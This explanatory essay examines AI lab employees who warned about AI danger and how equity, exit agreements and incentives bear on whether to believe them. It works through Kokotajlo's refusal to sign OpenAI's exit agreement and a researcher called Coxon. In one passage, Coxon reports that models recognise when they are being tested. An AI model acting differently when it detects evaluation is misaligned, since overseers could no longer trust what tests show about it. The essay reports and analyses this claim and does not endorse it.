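# Former AI lab employees who gave up or made money when they warned about AI

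## How AI lab employees are paid, and what an insider warning is

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024, he gave up what he then believed was most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the same year, built an investment fund based on his forecast of where AI was heading. Its assets peaked at $45 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*. Both men warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

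A small group of current and former AI lab employees, called warners here, say in public that the technology or their company's conduct is dangerous. Some of them worked at Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. How much warners gave up or made on their shares doesn't settle whether to believe them, though coverage often treats it as if it did. Believing them involves separate questions of whether they mean what they say (sincerity), whether they are in a position to know it (competence), and whether it is true (accuracy). To judge how money bears on any of these, readers need to know what the money consisted of and exactly what the warner claimed.

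### Salary, equity and the vesting cliff

AI labs pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights whose value follows the shares. For many people at OpenAI, equity has been the larger part. The company expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).

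An employee earns this equity in portions as he works. The portions he has earned are vested equity, and the rest is unvested equity, which he loses when he leaves. Most technology companies add a vesting cliff, a minimum time that a new employee must stay before any equity vests. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the usual arrangement, in which the first quarter of the grant vests after one year.

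The labs have shortened the vesting cliff, the time employees must work before they receive any equity, as they compete for researchers. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and removed it in December, according to Nusca, so that new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in 2026, according to a researcher who left before reaching it. Two people who resign after the same number of months, for the same reasons, can therefore lose very different amounts depending on which lab hired them and when.

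Anthropic's staff receive options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. At the end of June 2026, the shares covered by outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than the holders would have to pay for them, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $50.1 billion of that had vested. The other $48 billion or so depended on conditions the holders had yet to meet, normally by staying at the company. Anthropic had also grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. On an ordinary schedule, they would still have much of their equity left to vest.

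### Profit participation units

In 2024, OpenAI's investors put money into a for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of its profits rather than ordinary stock, and the company similarly gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of restricted stock units and options, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity* explains. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes PPUs as essentially rights to future profits, though press reports often call them stock or shares.

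OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and now has conventional equity, in which all stockholders gain in proportion as the company's value rises, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The older profit participation units (PPUs) still exist, and *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide for OpenAI staff by the wealth manager Aspiriant, covers them alongside newer grants of restricted stock units (RSUs). The difference between PPUs and conventional equity matters most for people who left in 2024, because they held a contractual claim that OpenAI had designed, and few outsiders knew what rights it carried.

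### Turning shares into cash

Vested equity in a private AI lab is hard to turn into cash. Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, but a private lab's shares have no public market, and the labs restrict private sales. In practice, employees wait for either a stock-market listing or a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and in which holders can sell shares for cash to buyers it has approved.

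A company can control who sells equity in a tender offer and how much they sell. In December 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity at $210 a share, and about 400 current and former employees qualified. Under the conditions reported by Goldman (2024) in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, only holders who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part, and nobody could sell more than $10 million. If holders offered more than SoftBank wanted, current staff came first, and former staff could count on selling only $2 million each. Former staff had faced worse terms in earlier offers, including penalties for joining a competitor, but OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that it had changed this.

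These rules give a company power over former employees long after their units vest. By excluding a former employee from share sales, the company can keep him from cashing in his units for years without taking any away. More than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI stock in October 2025, according to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, which cites Reuters. Roughly 75 of them reached the cap of $30 million each, so about one seller in eight received about a third of the money.

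Anthropic went through both stages within a single year. In April 2026 it completed a tender offer of about $4.66 billion at just under $26 a share. In November it priced its listing at $83 a share, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports. Before the listing, its main class of shares had no public market, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anyone who sold in April received less than a third of the listing price. Shares forfeited that spring were likewise valued at about three times as much by November, so a figure for what a warner "gave up" should include the date used to value the shares.

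When a company lists its shares, insiders usually have to wait for a set period before selling theirs. This agreement, called a lock-up, is meant to keep them from flooding the market. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages and covers former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Eligible staff could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and a further 35 per cent after the company's 2026 annual results. OpenAI is further from listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" while concern about AI safety was high, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

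### Three departures

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher equity worth $1.2 million, vesting evenly over four years with a twelve-month cliff. That is $25,000 a month, but none of it vests until her first anniversary. If she resigns after eleven months, she leaves with only her salary. If she resigns after eighteen, she keeps $450,000 in vested equity and loses the remaining $750,000. But if the company is not publicly listed and holds no tender offer that she can join, she gets no cash for the equity she keeps.

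Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 resembles the first case. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months, two months short of the cliff. Her headline's reference to him giving up "his equity" is fair if readers understand that none of it had vested. Any employee who quits loses the part of a grant that he has not yet worked for. By leaving in September instead of November, Coxon lost the first portion, for which he had already done two-thirds of the work. That portion would be an eighth of a four-year grant. He kept equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a financial stake in the industry after leaving it.

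Andrew Ho's position is the third case. Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 in shares, a huge proportion of his net worth, and could not legally sell them until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up that followed had ended. Under the twelve-month vesting cliff that OpenAI had used until April 2025, he would have left with no shares. While he was unable to sell, he was publicly telling former colleagues that the labs were overvalued and that they should sell while they could. OpenAI's listing is on hold, so there is no known date when he will be able to sell.

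### Two promises about speech

The agreements a former employee has signed can limit what he may say. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's secret information. It would forbid him from saying, for example, "The model they plan to release in March failed its internal test for help with biological weapons." It does not by itself forbid criticism, such as calling the company reckless.

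A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using public facts. It would forbid a former employee from saying "They released their last model too early, as anyone can see from the test results on their own website," although this reveals no secret. Technology companies have an obvious reason to ask for confidentiality, since a departing researcher may take valuable methods to a rival. A ban on criticism protects the company's reputation by keeping the criticism from people who might have wanted to hear it.

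Until May 2024, the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign contained both promises. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, wrote that the agreement banned criticism for life and that even admitting it existed would breach it. Under terms like these, the public could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content or legally bound.

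Confidentiality agreements have a similar but milder effect. Someone who has promised only to keep secrets can publish his judgement but must withhold the evidence that would best support it. When a warning lacks detail, outsiders often can't tell whether a contract prevents the person from saying more or he has nothing specific to report.

### What insiders claim

Insiders who warn about AI tend to mix different kinds of claims, as Coxon did in his resignation post. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints a long Turkish translation of the post, in which Coxon makes claims about how the companies behave, what his colleagues privately think, and what AI will soon be able to do.

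Inside access helps most with facts about a company's conduct. An employee reads the internal messages and sees which tests the company ran and which it skipped. Other people can also check such claims against evidence. Piper's report on the exit agreement relied on the document itself, and OpenAI changed its terms within the month. But nobody sees the whole of a large company, least of all after four months. Coxon's claim is also less specific than it first sounds. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was that both labs were racing to build AI that can improve itself, and that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners. He was well placed to observe the race, which is a matter of fact, but calling it irresponsible is a judgement that a reader may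 share without having worked at either lab.

Working at a lab still helps a good deal in reporting what colleagues believe, because outsiders hear only what people say in public. Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers who choose their words carefully for the press admit their fears in private. But people talk most to colleagues who think as they do, so a worried researcher probably hears more worry than a cheerful one would. Coxon's post also complicates his general claim about AI's builders, because he says later in it that many people at OpenAI have not taken the risks to heart.

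Colleagues can confirm or deny such a report, and one confirmed Coxon's. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply is stronger evidence than another resignation letter would be, because he still worked at Anthropic and was speaking against his employer's interests. But he is only one senior employee, and his reply doesn't show how many others agree.

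Inside access helps least with forecasts. Coxon predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and transform whole fields overnight. Lab researchers do see unreleased models and internal trends some months before the public does, which helps somewhat with predictions about next year. It helps much less with predictions about the end of the decade, and people with similar access disagree about those. Ho told Roytburg that most of his peers thought they were close to AI that could improve itself by doing its own research. He thought they were wrong because the models lacked "research taste", meaning they were poor at proposing experiments and at recognising which results mattered. Ho had a commercial reason to hold this view, since his new company was going to sell training data for those skills. Even so, he and Coxon had both worked on frontier models at OpenAI, quite possibly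 in the same months, and their forecasts differed.

In an insider's warning, an observation and a forecast can read as one claim. Mills ends her article by describing Coxon as one of several people who have seen the most capable systems up close and who warn that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it". One thing Coxon said he saw was models recognising when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of the work. Researchers elsewhere can test for that. He infers the danger to humanity partly from that observation and partly from assumptions about how fast the models will improve and whether anyone will learn to control them. His months inside Anthropic give him much less of an advantage in judging those assumptions.

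## What a financial loss or gain can show about a warner

Many people who doubted Coxon's warning asked who would profit from it. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies hoping for trillion-dollar listings must persuade investors that they sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Other critics suspect the labs of spreading fear to get regulation that suits them. A warner's defenders often reply by pointing to the shares he gave up.

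### The charge that danger sells

The advertising charge has four premises:

- If AI could kill everyone, it must be extraordinarily powerful.
- Investors and customers pay more for AI that they think is powerful.
- The person giving the warning gains when they pay more, usually because he owns shares.
- He gives the warning for the sake of that gain, whether or not he believes it.

The inference that a dangerous AI must be powerful is fairly easy to accept, but it is weaker than it seems. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely deal with a few work emails. However, the warnings mostly concern systems that their makers can't control, and few customers would want one handling their emails.

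The evidence that fear raises what people will pay is mostly anecdotal. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thought it had worked brilliantly. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to build excitement, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending enormous amounts of money, much of it borrowed.

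Other facts suggest that fear is bad for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of deliberately using talk of extinction as a tactic, which he calls radically new. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. If danger reliably attracted buyers, one of those industries would presumably have noticed. Altman's reluctance to list OpenAI while people were worried about safety is also odd if alarm helps sell shares. The labs' paid advertising is much gentler than talk of extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

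Executives and most lab staff gain when the company's value rises, because they hold equity. But only the claim that people warn for the sake of that gain bears on their sincerity, and several critics don't make that claim about everyone. Serazio writes that the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not", and that the risks may also be real. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher in *The AI Con*, which Religion News Service quotes. They accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are genuinely concerned, but say that others, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, hype the danger to attract investment.

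What lab staff say in private is some evidence about their motives, because they aren't saying it to sell AI. Insiders spend their nights and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If Coxon is right that many executives play down their fears in public, that counts against the charge that their warnings are advertising, because an executive who used fear to sell AI would exaggerate his fears. But the evidence that executives play down their fears is largely Coxon's own account.

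### The charge that fear buys regulation

The regulatory version of the charge is that frightened governments impose rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to serve themselves. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Earlier, when Altman suggested that the US government should license AI developers, Emad Mostaque, who then ran the rival company Stability AI, described licences as "a kinda moat" (The Conversation, *No, AI probably won’t kill us all*).

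Kayser-Bril thinks the labs wanted less regulation. In his account, executives talked about extinction in 2023 because European politicians were negotiating a law on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and a vast future danger made those harms look small. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender made a similar complaint to the BBC, saying the companies were drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

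A company can want one law and oppose another, so Sacks and Kayser-Bril could both be right about different laws. But if critics count both stricter and weaker regulation as the reward for spreading fear, almost any political outcome will seem to confirm their charge. A better test is whether the lab supported particular bills that would cost it more than they would cost its competitors.

### Gains other than shares

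A warner who holds no shares in any AI company doesn't profit when investors pay more for AI, so a wish to raise share prices can't explain why he spoke. The charge that he wants regulation for financial gain fails for the same reason, since a licence that protects OpenAI from small competitors doesn't benefit a former employee with no stake in OpenAI. Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, so he still has a financial motive, though a weaker one than before.

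If danger implies power, and the appearance of power raises prices, then a warner with no money in AI may still be helping to sell it. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) says that outsiders such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who repeat alarming stories about AI models to awed audiences, may be "the best advertising money can’t buy". TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt but still argues that claims of doom inflate the companies' own claims. This objection is to the effect of a warning, and even a sincere and accurate warning could have that effect.

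A warner without shares can still gain attention, an audience, and standing among people who share his fears. Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and his resignation set off an international debate. Such warners can also benefit financially. Nonprofits that work on AI risk hire former lab staff, often with money from donors who share the worry, and Bender and Hanna list research funding among the motives they suspect.

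An audience or a donor-funded post gives a warner a different incentive from shares in an AI company. A shareholder benefits if people think AI is powerful and profitable, but would probably prefer that they not think it needs to be shut down. A warner with an audience or a donor-funded post benefits if people keep thinking AI is dangerous, and may find it awkward to say later that he has changed his mind.

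Nobody has measured how large such gains are for AI warners, but there is some evidence from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues, but reputational rewards were otherwise weak. In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous, which rules out fame as a reward. Most AI warners use their names, and their subject interests far more people than accounting fraud does, so the fraud cases probably understate what they can gain.

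### Costly signals, cheap talk and statements against interest

Economists have worked out when a sacrifice can reveal what someone believes. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why employers would pay graduates more even if a degree taught nothing useful for the job. Able people find a degree easier to get. If the extra pay makes the effort worthwhile for them but not for others, only able people will study, and employers can identify them by their degrees. An act like this is called a costly signal, and it is informative because someone without the hidden quality would be unlikely to find it worthwhile.

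The public can't directly see whether a warner believes the warning, but a financial loss can be evidence of it. Suppose two researchers would each lose $1 million in equity by speaking out. One believes the warning and would pay $2 million for the freedom to give it. The other doesn't believe it, but would get attention and job offers worth $300,000 to him. Only the believer would speak, so her loss is evidence that she is sincere. If the loss were only $200,000, both would speak, and the public couldn't use it to tell them apart. The same would be true if the loss stayed at $1 million but the attention and job offers were worth $1.5 million. The amount a warner gave up therefore means little until it is compared with what an insincere person could have gained by giving the same warning.

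The loss must also be connected to the warning, because people also forfeit unvested equity when they leave over a bad manager or for a better offer. A loss that the warner could have avoided by keeping quiet is more revealing, such as the one Kokotajlo accepted when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Even then, how much someone gives up depends on what he thinks the shares are worth. Someone who agrees with Ho that the labs are overvalued, or who expects humanity to be dead before he can sell, will think he is giving up less than the newspapers report.

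Most warnings are what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing and that the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an expert who knows the truth and sends a message to a listener, who then decides what to do. They showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the two want nearly the same thing.

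Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely as far as the public knows, and the warner wants the public to react as if it were 10 points higher than it is. The public can't rely on him for an exact figure. If people took his figure at face value, he would add 10, and once they allowed for that, he would add more. At best, they can rely on him to say whether the danger is below or above 30. They will react as if it were 15 if he says "below" and 65 if he says "above", the middle of each range. If the true figure is exactly 30, he wants a reaction of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he is indifferent between the two answers. Below 30 he does better by saying "below", and above 30 by saying "above", so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted the public to overreact by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from what he said.

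A warner who has given up nothing may still be worth listening to, especially on a rough question such as whether the danger is serious. Their exact probability estimates deserve less trust, because a small wish to alarm people is enough to distort them.

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it. American courts admit some second-hand statements of this kind as evidence, on the grounds that a reasonable person wouldn't say something so damaging to himself unless he thought it was true. A costly signal, such as a researcher forfeiting her shares, harms the person who sends it even if nobody listens. By contrast, an employee who keeps his shares and tells the public that his company is dangerous loses money only if people believe him and the shares fall.

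This makes it hard to classify Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon. A senior Anthropic employee who says there is no plan yet is speaking against his interest if alarm leads to strict regulation and lower share prices, but in his interest if the advertising charge is right and alarm raises share prices. No one can say whether an employee's warning was brave or self-serving without knowing how investors respond to warnings, and the evidence on that is poor.

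### The inference in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how far a financial sacrifice should move a reader's opinion of a warner. In the example, 500 of 1,000 warners are sincere. Thirty per cent of the sincere warners give up equity, as do 3 per cent of the insincere ones, which makes 150 sincere people and 15 insincere ones. If a reader knows only that a warner gave up equity, the chance that he is sincere is 150 in 165, or about 91 per cent, up from 50 per cent.

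Now suppose that sincere warners' claims are right 40 per cent of the time and insincere ones' 20 per cent. A warner's claim then has a 30 per cent chance of being true before you know anything about his equity. Among the 165 who gave up equity, 63 are right (60 sincere and 3 insincere), or about 38 per cent. The table adds some variations.

| What you know about the warner | Chance he is sincere | Chance his claim is true |
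|---|---|---|
| Nothing about his equity | 50% | 30% |
| He gave up equity | 91% | 38% |
| He kept his equity | 42% | 28% |
| He gave up equity, but fame makes insincere warners five times as likely to do so | 67% | 33% |
| He is certainly sincere | 100% | 40% |

A tenfold difference in behaviour is almost enough to establish that a warner who gives up his shares means what he says. It does little to show that he is right, because sincere warners in this example are right only 40 per cent of the time, and even a perfect test of sincerity couldn't raise the chance that his claim is true above that. Keeping the shares is weaker evidence against a warner than critics tend to assume, because most sincere people in the example keep theirs too. A warner who keeps them is only slightly less likely to be right than one about whom you know nothing.

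Evidence about the claim itself can change the probability that a warner is right much more than his financial loss or gain can. Suppose 30 per cent of warners are right. Those who are right can produce a supporting document 60 per cent of the time, and those who are wrong can produce an equally convincing one 10 per cent of the time. A warner who produces such a document then has a 72 per cent chance of being right, even if you know nothing about his shares.

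In the example, a sacrifice counts as evidence of truth only because it is evidence of sincerity. A defender of the warners could object that people who have seen something alarming inside a lab may be more willing to give up money than people with a vague worry. In that case, a larger sacrifice suggests that they saw something more alarming, and 38 per cent is too low.

But there is also reason to think a warner's estimate of the danger is too high. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees misread the evidence badly enough to resign in alarm, about five sincere people would give up equity and warn the public even if there were no danger. The people who leave are likely to be the most worried employees, and the most worried estimate in a large group is usually too high, even when everyone is honest. The share of researchers with the same access who had come to the same conclusion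 would be more informative.

The figure of 40 per cent stands for competence, and the better objections to Coxon concern his competence rather than his money. Prospect objects that commentators assumed the people building AI must know best and hardly asked what their claims were based on. When pressed on how AI would end humanity, Coxon suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, an answer GZERO Media found unclear. Both objections would still apply to a warner who had given away everything he owned.

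### What makes people believe a speaker

Psychologists have found that people trust a speaker more when he argues against his own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but when he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Coming from a criminal didn't make the case for tougher courts any stronger, but it removed the readers' usual reason to dismiss him. Textbooks still cite the result, including Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*.

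Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained the effect in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Participants learned about a politician's background or audience, then read his speech attacking a company for polluting a river. They judged him less biased and more persuasive if he had business connections or was addressing business people than if he or his audience were environmentalists.

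The three psychologists distinguished two reasons why a listener might discount a speaker. The speaker may be unwilling to say what he really thinks, which they called reporting bias, or his experience may have distorted his view, which they called knowledge bias. When a warner gives up his equity, listeners have one less reason to suspect reporting bias. The sacrifice doesn't reduce knowledge bias, because a researcher who has spent three years among colleagues obsessed with extinction is still influenced by that experience after he leaves. An audience impressed by the sacrifice may stop looking for either bias.

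Declaring a financial interest is a poor substitute for not having one. Fortune (2025) reported that when Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks and called it "one of the good guys", he disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Many people would consider that disclosure sufficient, an assumption that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could inspect the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was high.

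Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who wanted a high estimate suggested about $20 when the other person didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Participants discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They estimated about $18 on average with disclosure and $17 without it. The experimenters thought some advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and others exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice.

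These experiments suggest that audiences are bad at deciding how much a conflict of interest should count. People may give a warner too much credit for making a sacrifice, or a shareholder too much credit for disclosing his shares. However, none of the experiments used AI researchers as speakers, and guessing the contents of a jar is very different from judging the risk of extinction.

### When accusers are paid

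If money made accusers unreliable, paying them should produce many false accusations. The United States pays accusers on a large scale under the False Claims Act, which lets someone who knows of a fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. The law is most useful to employees in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent in all the others, and the gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries. Whistleblowers who sued successfully under the Act collected an average of $46.7 million each.

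That comparison shows that rewards bring people forward, but it is little help in judging whether paid accusations are true. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to testing this. They examined more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, and used the fact that appeals courts had made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country before others. Where the rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5 per cent longer, and the proportion of cases that ended in a settlement rose by about 3 per cent. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would probably have dismissed more of them quickly. A settlement is better evidence of fraud than an accusation alone, though it isn't proof.

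In a well-known study, Dyck and colleagues reported that 82 per cent of named employee whistleblowers said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given very different duties, but Dey and colleagues point out that this figure rests on 17 people. In their larger sample, whistleblowers' annual income was about 8.6 per cent lower in the long run than that of similar colleagues, a loss of some $6,500 a year. The expected reward was about $140,000. A whistleblower can therefore gain financially overall and still have made a sound accusation.

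Researchers have also studied whether whistleblowers affect the outcome of a case, whatever their motives. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,133 American enforcement actions between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. Penalties against companies averaged about $77 million more in those 145 cases, after allowing for how serious the violation was, and prison sentences were nearly 22 months longer. The journal version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), reports the same pattern. These findings are weak evidence about rewards, because Congress created the financial regulator's large reward programme only in 2010, near the end of the period.

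The link between whistleblowing and heavier penalties is also disputed. In *Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?* (2019), Kuvvet argued that the 11 most extreme cases produced the result. He added that serious misconduct leads to both heavy penalties and whistleblowing, much as serious medical emergencies lead to both treatment and ambulance calls. In *A Response to "Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?"* (2019), three of the original researchers replied that their findings didn't depend on extreme cases alone and that he had misunderstood how they identified whistleblowers.

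Paid whistleblowing works as well as it does largely because the money comes late. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower gets nothing unless the government recovers money, and he may spend years and much of his own money finding out whether it will. Someone who knows his accusation is false therefore has little reason to begin. A similar scheme could work for claims about an AI lab's conduct, such as that it skipped a safety test it had promised to run, because an investigator could check the records. It couldn't work for the claim that AI may kill everyone by 2030. A warner who makes a forecast like that gets attention and job offers immediately, and he keeps them even if he turns out to be wrong. An investor who bets on his own forecast loses money if he is wrong, but he may also profit by persuading others to buy what he owns.

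## Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement

Kokotajlo could have kept all his vested equity by signing the exit agreement and never criticising OpenAI again. Refusing gained him only the freedom to speak, which makes his case an unusually clear test of sincerity. The case is also odd because OpenAI withdrew its threat to take the equity within weeks, and he never lost the money.

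### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

When employees joined OpenAI, the papers for their profit participation units (PPUs) included a short clause headed "Release of Claims", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI: Exodus*. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the partnership that issued the units. If they didn't sign, OpenAI would cancel their units. Leavers lost their unvested units anyway, so the clause put their vested units at risk.

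A general release is normally a waiver in which both sides give up the right to sue each other over past events. Piper, who broke the story for Vox, said that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had thought much about the clause. When people resigned, they discovered that OpenAI's "general release" was a long contract that also contained a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality agreement that covered the release itself, and terms on arbitration, soliciting and "noninterference". The original clause mentioned only a release of claims, so a departing employee could perhaps have satisfied it by signing a plain waiver, but few people would risk their savings on that reading.

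The lifelong ban on criticism covered even private conversations. As Piper read it, a former employee might breach it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor.

Departing employees also had to keep the agreement secret, so they couldn't warn their colleagues. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company silenced hundreds of former employees this way while many current employees had no idea. The secrecy would also have made it hard for anyone deciding whether to sign to find out if others had refused and what had happened to them.

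Companies sometimes pay departing staff for promises like these, usually with severance. OpenAI offered departing employees only the vested equity they already had. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and Piper found only one other major company, TikTok, with a similar practice.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the original clause allowed 60 days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

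Most people gave in. One former employee, whom Vox did not name, refused and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him in new documents that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers. The partnership's founding documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell. This was in some ways cleverer than threatening to cancel his equity, because OpenAI could carry out the threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

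### What Kokotajlo did

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", meaning to spend more on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving the models. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

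He then declined to sign the exit agreement. The best record of his reasons is a few comments he made on LessWrong that spring, after the user simeon_c suggested that donors should reward him and asked how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but had probably been about 85 per cent of his family's net worth "at least". When another user asked him to clarify, he confirmed that the family was keeping $15 of every $100 it would have had with the equity.

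Kokotajlo explained, "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, was "a bit scared of media attention", and didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He also clarified that he still wasn't free to say everything, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. Refusing to sign the exit papers had only spared him new obligations.

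Some readers assumed that Kokotajlo meant unvested equity. One of them later added a correction after learning that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal". The mistake was understandable, since even people who followed the company closely didn't expect it to make someone give up vested equity to keep his right to criticise it.

His comments indicate that he had no particular warning to deliver at the time, so he was giving up money to be free to deliver one later. That is good evidence that he had truly lost faith in OpenAI and expected to have something worth saying. It is less direct evidence about his later statements, such as his estimate in June of a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, because a person who sincerely distrusts his employer can still exaggerate an estimate.

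### How much he stood to lose

The New York Times put Kokotajlo's vested equity at roughly $1.7 million and called it the vast majority of his net worth. Gazetteer SF gives the same amount, but others, including TIME and his Wikipedia entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, say about $2 million. The difference may be due to rounding, or someone may have confused the equity with the family's total wealth. If $1.7 million was 85 per cent of the total, the total was $2 million, and the family would have had about $300,000 left without the equity. Both the dollar amount and the percentage come from Kokotajlo, and OpenAI has not published the number of units he held.

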